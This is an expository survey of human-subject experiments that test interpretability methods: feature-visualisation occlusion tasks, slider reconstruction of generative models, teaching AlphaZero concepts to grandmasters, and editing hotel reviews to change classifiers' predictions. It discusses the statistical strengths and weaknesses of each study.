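The participant sees nine reference images for a unit. Beside them is a photo that strongly excites the unit, with two copies of it below. Each copy has a square patch that covers 16% of the picture and has the average colour of the pixels it hides. A program has placed one patch where it leaves the unit's activation lowest and the other where it leaves it highest. The participant must choose the copy that excites the unit more. If the references are full of dogs' eyes, and one patch hides a dog's face while the other hides some lawn, the right choice is the copy with the hidden lawn.

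Five groups did this task with different references:

- synthetic images from feature visualisation;
- natural photos that strongly excite the unit;
- a mixture of five natural and four synthetic images;
- natural photos blurred everywhere except in the region that matters most to the unit;
- no references, as the control condition.

Each group had 50 crowd workers, who each did 18 test trials, each on a different unit of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Workers also had to get at least two of three very easy attention-check trials right and complete a block of four practice trials without a mistake within five attempts. They had to choose each side at least once, and spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions and between 90 seconds and 15 minutes on the whole experiment. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced anyone who failed any check. The control group had lower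 minimum times and didn't have to pass the practice block, because its trials had no clear answer without references.

### What the references added

| References | Accuracy | Correct out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% (68% in the abstract) | about 12.1 |
| Natural, mixed or blurred | 66–67% | about 12 |
| None | 60% | 10.8 |
| Guessing | 50% | 9 |

Synthetic images helped people get between one and two more trials right than without references. The margins of error (two standard errors) are four points for the synthetic group and three for the control group. Combining them gives a gain of 7 ± 5 points, which is between less than half a trial and just over two trials.

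The four kinds of references did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that synthetic images convey causes better than ordinary photos. The small gain over the control group may come partly from the practice trials. Participants with references had practised until they made no mistakes, which trained them and removed people who couldn't do the task.

The control group scored 60% using common sense alone. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the scores of some simple strategies that need no references, such as always choosing the copy with a visible centre. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden scores 63%, as does choosing the one whose patch covers the more uniform area. The main-object score is the average for three of the researchers, who judged each picture separately. A majority vote among them would have scored 70%, more than any group of crowd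 workers achieved. But voting evens out individual mistakes, so it would probably have raised the participants' scores too.

Two of the researchers also did every trial in all five conditions. They scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, although they had designed the task and saw the same photos repeatedly. Carelessness among the crowd workers is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores.

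Accuracy generally depended more on the unit than on the choice of references. People did well on a unit that apparently responds to yellow and black, but scored clearly below chance on another. They also tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation, so some mistakes may come from trials in which the effects differed only slightly.

### Choosing between whole photos

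The team had used an easier task in an earlier paper, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). Participants saw two different photos, one that strongly excites a unit and one that barely does, and had to say which was which. The references included examples of both kinds. Ten people tested in a laboratory were right 92% of the time with natural references, 82% with synthetic ones and close to 50% with none. When the team repeated the comparison online with 260 people for the occlusion study, the scores were 84% with natural references and 65% with synthetic ones.

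*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures an explanation's usefulness by how much it raises the accuracy of people's predictions. In the laboratory, synthetic images raised accuracy by about 32 percentage points and natural images by about 42. In the occlusion task, each raised it by about seven.

Participants can do the easier task using correlates alone. Someone who notices only that the references contain dogs will pick the photo with the dog, without knowing whether the unit responds to eyes or fur. In the occlusion task, both copies show the same dog, so the participant has to know which part matters. This could be why natural photos lost their lead. If so, it would count slightly in favour of synthetic images, since their disadvantage disappeared when causes mattered more. But all the scores in the occlusion task were so close to the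 control group's that a lead for either kind of image would have been hard to detect.

In a second experiment with 23 people, Borowski and colleagues found that participants familiar with image networks did no better than lay participants. Accuracy fell to 73% for natural references and about 65% for synthetic ones when participants saw only one strongly activating image.

### Clearer synthetic images

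The older visualisation method may have done poorly because its images are hard to read. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an alternative called MACO. Any picture can be broken down into wave patterns, each with a strength (magnitude) and a position (phase). MACO fixes the strengths at their average for natural photos and optimises only the positions, so the algorithm can't fill the image with fine-grained noise.

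To test MACO, researchers recruited 191 people for a version of the occlusion task and analysed the answers of 174, excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. One group saw images from the older method, another saw MACO images, a third saw MACO images with a mask that fades out the less important parts, and a control group saw no reference images. Each person did 57 trials on units from three networks.

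The units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a named class such as "peacock" or "broccoli". This made the original task too easy. In a pilot study with 42 people, the control group was right 83% of the time, because the patch with the smaller effect on activation often lay on the background, and people could usually answer correctly by choosing the copy with the visible object. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved that patch onto another object or a different part of the same object.

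They report the results as changes in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Compared with no references, MACO images raised the log-odds by 0.92 without the mask and 0.69 with it, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5 and 2.0. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without references has odds of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.5 gives about 3.8, or 79% correct, and multiplying them by 2.0 gives 3.0, or 75% correct.

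Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group shown older images, which did not differ significantly from the control group. However, the reported differences imply that the older images would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 66%, close to the gain in the 2021 experiment. The two studies' results are therefore more similar than their significance tests suggest.

The MACO result is good evidence that people can read the new images more easily. It is weaker evidence about whether synthetic images reveal causes that can't be seen in photos, because no group saw natural photos. Someone who recognises a peacock in the synthetic image only has to choose the copy in which the peacock is still visible, and the word "peacock" alone might have helped just as much.

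### Larger networks and less extreme photos

Larger networks might be easier to explain because they have more units, so fewer units would have to respond to several unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the easier task of choosing between whole photos. They compared nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images, others on 400 million. About 30 people judged each of 767 randomly selected units.

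With natural references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand, and the most modern designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Synthetic references helped less than natural ones for every network, and tended to help less for the more accurate networks. The visualisation method may partly explain that decline, since its developers had tuned it mainly on GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues found that it produces unreadable images for newer networks. But accuracy with natural photos, which need no such tuning, did not improve with scale either.

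The study also tested how much the scores depend on extreme examples. Normally, participants chose between the photos that activate a unit most and least in the whole collection. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same references but had participants choose between slightly less extreme photos. Accuracy dropped sharply, even when the stronger photo came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. With synthetic references, it fell almost to chance. People who can recognise the photos that activate a unit most may therefore know little about how it usually behaves.

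### A similarity score in place of participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced human participants with DreamSim, a program trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images are.

Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and s(q, E) the average similarity of a photo q to the references in E. The program calculates how much better q fits the strong references than the weak ones:

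Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

For a strongly activating photo q⁺ and a weakly activating photo q⁻, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability, and α controls how quickly the probability rises. In an invented example, q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so Δ(q⁺) is 0.3. For q⁻, the similarities are 0.35 and 0.45, so Δ(q⁻) is −0.1. With α = 5, the probability is σ(5 × 0.4) = σ(2), or 0.88. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

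Across the units from the 2023 study, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. Because only about 30 people judged each unit, a perfect predictor would have reached about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to select the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks, and tested them with 236 new participants. People did best on the predicted easy units and worst on the predicted hard ones. This is a stronger test than the correlation because the predictions came before the human data.

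They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest average, and more accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a network they tracked through training, the average score peaked after the first of 100 passes through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect that networks first learn simple features such as colours and later replace them with complex ones that are harder to recognise. The score was above chance even before training, apparently because many units responded to colour, so a high score doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful.

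In a small exploratory comparison, sparse autoencoder features did not score systematically higher than a network's original units. But volunteers in Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' study rated autoencoder features far more interpretable than channels. The two studies used different networks and autoencoders. Volunteers can also give a high rating to photos that share an idea but look quite different overall, and DreamSim may not capture that shared idea.

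A single similarity score also can't distinguish a unit with one vague theme from a unit with two clear ones. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces separate automatic measures of how clear the common theme of a unit's examples is and whether the examples contain several distinct meanings. The paper compares its measures with human perception in user studies.

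The 2024 score was validated only on the task of choosing between whole photos. It measures whether the photos that activate a unit look alike, but not whether people could tell which part of a photo activates it.

### What a patch leaves untested

The occlusion experiment used only the 20 photos that activate each unit most. People would probably find it harder to predict the effects of patches on ordinary photos, because accuracy in the easier task fell sharply for slightly less extreme photos.

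A patch also removes colour, texture and shape together, so it can't show which of them excites the unit. Patching only tests the effect of removing something. If a unit responds to eyes, adding eyes to a photo of a wall should raise its activation, but no trial tested this. Patches could also make photos so unnatural that the network responds abnormally. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this and found that the network's top five labels before and after patching overlapped for 97.8% of the photos. This suggests that the network as a whole still responded normally, but it is weaker evidence about individual units, whose activation can change a lot without affecting the labels.

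With only two options, participants can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose one patch hides a dog's whole head and collar, and the other hides some grass. Participants who think the unit responds to eyes, to snouts or to collars will all choose the copy with the hidden grass and be marked correct. People who design their own intervention, as in an experiment where participants edit hotel reviews, have to decide which possible cause to change.

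## Learning what an internal direction means: slider reconstruction and chess puzzles

In the occlusion experiments, participants had to work out what a unit responds to from a few reference images. People often learn more from practice, such as turning an unlabelled knob and watching what happens. Practice might also teach them a concept they have no word for, which would count as a failure on a naming test. Two experiments tested this kind of learning. In one, participants moved sliders that controlled the internal numbers of image generators. In the other, chess grandmasters solved puzzles built from directions inside a chess program.

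### The reconstruction task

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, studied generative models that turn a short list of numbers, z, into an image or a curve, g(z). Each number in the list is a dimension of the model and gets its own slider. For each question, the software picks two lists at random, z and z′. It shows g(z), which the participant controls, and g(z′), which is the target. The participant moves the sliders until

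d(g(z), g(z′)) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between the two outputs and ε is the tolerance. The screen shows the level of agreement as the sliders move. Participants who have tried for 30 seconds (45 in a later experiment) may skip the question.

The model computes its output from z alone, so the dimensions of z cause the output. Moving one slider is an intervention on one dimension with all the others held fixed. The experiment tests whether people can learn what each dimension does.

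In an invented example, two models each draw a circle from two sliders. In model A, slider 1 (z₁) sets the radius and slider 2 (z₂) sets the brightness. In model B, the radius is z₁ + z₂ and the brightness is z₁ − z₂. The circle starts with radius 3 and brightness 3, and the target has radius 7 and brightness 3. The distance to the target is the difference in radius plus the difference in brightness, and the tolerance is 0.5.

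| | Model A: sliders | Distance | Model B: sliders | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 4 | (3, 0) | 4 |
| Raise slider 1 by 2 | (5, 3) | 2 | (5, 0) | 4 |
| Next move | (7, 3) | 0 | (5, 2) | 0 |

In model B, raising slider 1 improves the radius by 2 but makes the brightness wrong by 2, so the distance stays at 4. Raising slider 2 alone has the same result. Participants who watch only the distance can't tell that they are halfway to the solution. Those who have learned that raising both sliders changes only the radius can solve the problem quickly.

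Model A is disentangled, meaning each dimension controls one of the factors that generated the data. Model B is entangled. Several automatic scores measure disentanglement. The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more information the most informative dimension carries about each true factor than the second most informative one does. Another score, DCI disentanglement, is high if each dimension helps to predict only one factor. Both scores require the true factors, which are rarely known for real data. Ross and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had compared such scores with what people understand.

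Their software records:

- the share of questions the participant solves;
- the time per question;
- the total distance the sliders travel, in slider widths;
- the squared error between output and target, added up over the whole attempt;
- the participant's rating of the difficulty from 1 to 7.

It also logs which slider moved and in which direction, so the researchers can replay each attempt.

### Models with known factors

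The first experiment used two artificial datasets. dSprites consists of small black-and-white pictures of a shape, with five factors: the kind of shape, its size, its rotation, and its horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines, which Ross and colleagues made for the study, consists of curves with 64 points, each the sum of a straight line and a wave:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are the line's slope and height, and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. To solve a Sinelines question, participants had to bring at least 58 of the 64 points close to the target.

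For each dataset, the study compared three models with five dimensions each. The ground-truth model used the real factors as its dimensions. The autoencoder was trained to compress each example into five numbers and rebuild it, but nothing in its training encouraged each number to have a separate meaning. The variational autoencoder (VAE) was trained the same way, but with a penalty that keeps the numbers close to a standard random distribution, which often makes the dimensions easier to tell apart. Fifteen crowd workers per dataset tried five questions with each model, in random order.

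| Dataset and model | DCI | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

The task separated the autoencoders from the ground-truth models very clearly, even after a strict correction for the 435 statistical tests in the paper. The share of questions solved also ranked the models in the same order as the automatic scores.

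Both VAEs have a DCI score of 0.40, but participants found the dSprites VAE almost as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the ground truth. Comments from three people who thought aloud during a pilot study suggest why. The Sinelines VAE had one slider for slope and another for height, and mixed up only the properties of the wave. On the dSprites VAE, two sliders each moved the shape diagonally, so even placing it took some experimenting. A score averaged over all factors doesn't show which ones a model mixes, although this matters to people using the sliders.

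### A task that people can solve without learning anything

Ross and colleagues also tested a simpler, multiple-choice task. Participants saw a picture or curve and had to say whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In one version, they could look at other examples sorted into the three levels. In another, they could look at rows of pictures in which only that dimension changed.

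This task did not reliably separate the models, and in one case participants did better with the autoencoder than with the ground truth. With sorted examples of Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the ground truth. The autoencoder's examples within the "low" and "high" groups sometimes varied so little that people could match the curve to the right group by its appearance. Matching was harder for the ground-truth model because a wave's phase is circular, so its lowest and highest values produce nearly identical curves. Rotation in dSprites has the same problem. One participant called the approach "blind trust" in visual matching.

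The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple-choice tasks, because Ross and colleagues deliberately built this one to violate their own design principles. A better version could leave out pairs of values that look the same. But the result still shows that people can score well on questions about a concept by comparing surface appearance, which may also have happened in the tests with reference images.

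Participants could also solve reconstruction questions without much understanding. When they couldn't work out what the sliders meant, many moved them one at a time and watched for the agreement figure to peak. One participant said this was mindless enough that they could "hold a conversation" while doing it.

Several observations suggest that the better scores nevertheless reflect learning. People improved from the first questions to the last most consistently on the models that Ross and colleagues expected to be understandable. On the autoencoders they sometimes got worse, perhaps because they gave up. Those who understood the sliders also described moving them in a single pass, already knowing which direction to go. A stricter test would rule out trial and error by hiding the output after some practice, so that participants had to set all the sliders before seeing the result.

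### Handwritten digits

The next experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with no list of true factors. For each model, 15 participants tried seven questions. The study tested an autoencoder, a VAE and three models designed for disentanglement. InfoGAN learns to generate digits that another network can't distinguish from real ones, while keeping some of its dimensions informative about the image. The β-TCVAE is a VAE with an added penalty for statistical dependence between dimensions. The semi-supervised model is a β-TCVAE that also receives the digit's label during training, so participants could choose the digit with a button and adjust its style with sliders.

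| Model with five sliders | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% |
| VAE | 40% |
| InfoGAN | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | 62% |
| Semi-supervised | 73% |

The semi-supervised model did best, largely because people liked being able to pick the digit. Its designers had supplied that concept through the labels, so its lead is weak evidence that an algorithm can discover a concept that people can learn. The β-TCVAE is a fairer test because it had no labels. Its lead over the autoencoder is about 2.7 standard errors, which is encouraging but far from significant after the paper's correction for 435 tests.

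The difference between the best and worst models was probably larger than in the reported averages, because Ross and colleagues excluded everyone who solved none of the seven questions. In the versions with ten sliders, 42% of participants remained for the autoencoder and 88% for the semi-supervised model, and they solved 35% and 71% of the questions. Counting the excluded people as zeros lowers these averages to about 15% and 62%. Some of the excluded people failed only because they didn't notice the buttons, but that can't explain the autoencoder's high failure rate, since the autoencoder had no buttons.

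Ten students did the digit task while thinking aloud and labelled the sliders when they could. On average, only 20% of them could label a given autoencoder slider. Labels for the semi-supervised model's sliders often agreed. For example, the labels for one slider included "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw" (clockwise/counterclockwise). Labels for the β-TCVAE were less consistent, and one student compared working with it to a matching game in which "you know what you mean but there's not an agreed upon word for it". Such a slider would fail a naming test, even though the student could use it.

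The method has practical limits. Eight of the ten students complained that the agreement figure didn't match how similar the digits looked to them. The task used only ten sliders, whereas a sparse autoencoder has thousands of features, so people would need some way to work on small groups of them. The task also requires a model that generates something visible. A classifier doesn't produce an image that would change as the participant moves a slider.

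### Concepts that chess players may not have

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the program's activations. This is good evidence that the program represents ideas people already have, but a search that starts from a list of human concepts can't find any others.

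Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They published the final version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help another player or program solve a task, whether or not it has a shared name.

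AlphaZero chooses a move by searching possible continuations, guided by a neural network that picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning. The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves, because the ideas that decide such positions are probably ones the program learned late in training. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with one it rated worse.

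Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ the activations after t moves of the worse one. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and T is the length of the continuation. Minimising this sum favours vectors that use few units. The conditions require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the other after every move. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would meet every condition as written, so a working version must also require a minimum difference.

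Suppose a layer has three units and the minimum difference is 1. After one move, the activations are (3, 1, 2) in the preferred continuation and (1, 2, 2) in the worse one. After two moves, they are (4, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 2). The differences are (2, −1, 0) and (2, 0, −1), and the smallest vector that satisfies both conditions is (0.5, 0, 0). The first unit alone is enough to tell the continuations apart. Real layers have thousands of units and far fewer conditions, so many vectors would satisfy them. To narrow the choice, Schut and colleagues added worse continuations that branch off at the second and later moves.

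A vector that meets these conditions separates good plans from worse ones in AlphaZero's activations, but that alone does not show that the vector causes AlphaZero to choose the good plans. Researchers could test this by adding the vector to the activations or removing it during play and checking whether the chosen move changes.

### Filtering by teaching another network

Many of the vectors fitted only a single position or represented something familiar, so the researchers tested each concept on a network before showing any to people. For each concept, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept's vector separated AlphaZero's preferred continuation from a worse one. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities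 on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

In a control condition, the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because a student can improve by copying a stronger player on almost any set of positions. For the concepts plotted in the paper, students learned each concept's test positions faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level on the concept that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

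The next filter removed concepts that human games already express. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. For each collection, they computed a set of basic directions that describe its activations, then tried to rebuild the concept vector from a limited number, k, of these directions. The novelty score is

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

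They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 initial vectors, about 17 would pass both filters.

The novelty score compares human games with AlphaZero's, so it is only a rough guide to what people know. An idea that every grandmaster knows might count as new if it suits positions they rarely reach. The filter makes the remaining concepts less likely to be textbook ideas, but only experts can judge whether a particular concept is new to them.

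### Four grandmasters

The participants were four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of ranked players, all current or former world champions. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or last phase. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters were never told which puzzles shared a concept.

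| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but nearly half of the total gain came from the first, who had solved no puzzles before the lesson. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If the lesson had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the chance of at least eight rises in ten changes would be about 5%.

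The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small for these results. Scores fell by at least one puzzle on each of two concepts and didn't change on three. Since changes are whole numbers and the total gain was 11, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors, not the seven implied by the reported figures. This would still be significant if the 13 concepts were independent, but each person accounted for three or four of them.

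The grandmasters, unlike the student network, had no control group, which is a bigger problem than the small sample. After a dozen puzzles in which AlphaZero rejects the natural move, any strong player might start to look for unnatural ones, and that alone could raise the score. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but reply that players at this level always look for non-obvious ideas and so are harder to influence in this way. That is plausible, but training the student network on one concept's prototypes also improved its play in random positions, which suggests that general learning can be substantial.

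Because so few world champions are available, the grandmasters could serve as their own controls. Each could study puzzles for two concepts, then take tests on those two and two others. A larger improvement on the studied concepts would be evidence that they had learned those concepts in particular, while an equal improvement on all four would point to a general change in how they look at positions.

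In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This appears to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's position near the king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for two less valuable pieces. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but losing if it isn't. Because the comparison changes only the pawn's position, it explains the bishop's detour in the same way that a good counterfactual explains a classifier's label.

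In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by placing pieces better. They concede that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

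A concept can be learnable without matching an existing notion. The chess concepts had passed a filter designed to remove those that matched existing notions, so a poor result on a naming test would not be surprising. A learning test can still show that they are learnable if studying them helps people with new examples.

Learnability has its own weaknesses as a criterion. A failure to learn a concept doesn't establish that it is beyond people, because the result depends on the learner, the teaching method and the time available. The grandmasters had limited time and couldn't try their own moves against AlphaZero, an option Schut and colleagues suggest for future work. People can also learn to handle a mixture of two unrelated ideas, just as a patient participant can master both sliders of the entangled circle, so success doesn't establish that a concept is a single idea. An intruder test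 with chess puzzles could help. If grandmasters who had studied a concept could pick out the one puzzle in five that belonged to a different concept, that would suggest they had learned a single idea, even if none of them could name it.

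## Editing hotel reviews to change a classifier's prediction

Participants in the slider experiment could try a model as often as they liked, but most tests of text classifiers only ask people to predict what the model will do. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) combined the two tasks by asking participants to guess how a classifier would label a hotel review, then rewrite the review while the classifier's output updated. They chose this design in response to problems with the simulation tests that Hase and Bansal reported in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

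### The earlier simulation tests

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on two neural networks. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The study compared five kinds of explanation. One of them, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight for each word or attribute.

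In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an altered input, first without and then with an explanation of the original. The model was right on half the inputs, and half the alterations left its prediction unchanged. Participants therefore couldn't beat 50% by giving the true label or by always answering "no change".

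For film reviews, participants were right about 63% of the time before they saw explanations. The five explanation methods changed this by −1.9 to +3.8 percentage points, with margins of error of 9 to 13 points. The explanations may still have helped, because a real gain of ten points could have gone undetected. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, and explanations that compare an input with a typical training example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by almost 10. But these were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one on average.

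Some participants said they struggled to remember in the prediction phase what they had learned from the examples. The altered inputs were also odd because a program had written them. For example, it turned "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" into "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". This changed the model's label from positive to negative, but only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change after seeing explanations. LIME had given every word in the original a tiny weight, so its explanation didn't show that replacing three of them would change the label. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed that participants edit the inputs themselves, but Hase and Bansal decided against this because collecting predictions is easier to scale up.

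### Guess, then edit

Arora and colleagues used 1,600 hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented by paid crowd workers. People can tell them apart only about 60% of the time, but a linear classifier that adds up word weights reached 88% accuracy, and BERT, a neural language model, reached 90%. The task suits a test of explanations because common sense helps participants little, unlike in the occlusion experiments.

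Participants first guessed whether the model had labelled a review genuine or fake. They then saw the model's label and its confidence (the probability it gave that label), and had three minutes to change the label by editing the review. In the training phase, all groups except the controls also saw an explanation, usually as highlighted words. The prediction, confidence and highlights updated three seconds after each edit. Participants therefore had query access, meaning they could run the model on any input they liked.

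In the test phase, participants no longer saw explanations but still saw the live prediction and confidence. To reduce the memory problem, the study placed one test review after every two training reviews, with 20 training and 10 test reviews in 90 minutes. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

Participants were not allowed to change the experience described in the review. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not add "The staff was unfriendly". Edits written to measure concept effects need similar limits. A program discarded submissions that changed almost everything or deleted half the words, and the researchers checked the rest by hand.

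One of the reviews complains about rude staff and a dusty room. The model classifies it as fake with 98.1% confidence, and "My" and "family" are highlighted in the opening words "My family and I stayed here". When a participant changes "the rooms looked nice" to "the rooms were nice", the confidence falls only to 96.8%, so "looked" matters very little. A better hypothesis, based on the highlights, is that the model treats mentions of family as a sign that a review is fake. To test this, the participant could replace "My family and I" with "We". Suppose the confidence drops to 80%. The edit removed both highlighted words and added a new one, so it is still unclear which change caused the drop. Changing the phrase to "The family and I" restores "family" without "My". If the confidence rises to 97%, "family" was probably responsible. If it stays at 80%, "My" is the more likely cause.

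### What the explanations added

The study measured the share of labels that participants guessed correctly, the average drop in confidence, and the share of reviews whose label they flipped. For each measure y, Arora and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model:

y = β₀ + β_treatment · x_treatment + α_cohort · x_cohort

β₀ is the control group's average, and β_treatment is how much an explanation changes it. The researchers divided participants into five cohorts with different test reviews, and the α terms account for differences in how hard those reviews were. The formula has no term for individual participants. If the researchers fitted it to single reviews, it treats one person's ten answers as independent, which would make the margins of error too narrow.

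Each of the seven groups had about 25 people:

| Model and explanation | Labels guessed | Flipped, training | Flipped, test | Confidence drop, training | Confidence drop, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
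| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, the same plus word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly helped people guess the label. The margins of error for these differences are about five points, half as wide as in Hase and Bansal's study, so this is stronger evidence against a large benefit. The score may still understate what people learned, because it covers all 30 guesses, including the first, which participants made before seeing any explanation.

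For the linear model, the highlights were completely faithful because they showed the actual weights that produce its output. Participants who could see them flipped more than four times as many reviews as the control group. At test, this advantage almost vanished. Their edits lowered the model's confidence by 2.9 points more than the control group's. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5% level, but the interval in their table, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

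For BERT, LIME did not help even while its highlights were visible. Integrated gradients helped in training but not at test. This method adds up the model's response to each word along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. Both methods give local explanations, which cover one input at a time.

The most successful explanation came from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. Arora and colleagues trained it on BERT's labels for another 13,700 hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One group of participants saw highlights based on the linear model's weights, and another also saw lists of the 20 words that most strongly indicated each label. Only the group with the lists did significantly better than the control group in the test phase. Their edits lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the control group's did, and the share of reviews whose predicted label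 changed was 18.7 percentage points higher. These differences would remain significant even if the margins of error were somewhat wider.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations' accuracy. Highlights can only mark words already in the review, so they suggest what to remove but not what to add. The lists also supplied words to insert, and the same 40 words applied to every review, whereas the local highlights differed from review to review. A list of BERT's own most influential words, compiled by averaging local explanations over many reviews, might have worked just as well.

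### Knowledge of causes, or a list of words that work

The group with the word lists flipped the most labels but was no better than the control group at guessing labels. Someone needs to know only a few words that push the output in the right direction to lower the model's confidence, but to guess the label they have to weigh those words against everything else in the review. Arora and colleagues recommend the editing task partly because it can detect this incomplete knowledge.

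Knowledge of a classifier can be incomplete and still be causal. For example, the rule "removing this word makes the label 'fake' less likely" describes what would happen under an intervention, so it fits Woodward's account of explanation. The edits also tested whether the word lists applied to BERT. The words came from a model that imitated BERT and might have relied on different cues, but BERT's confidence fell when participants used them in their edits.

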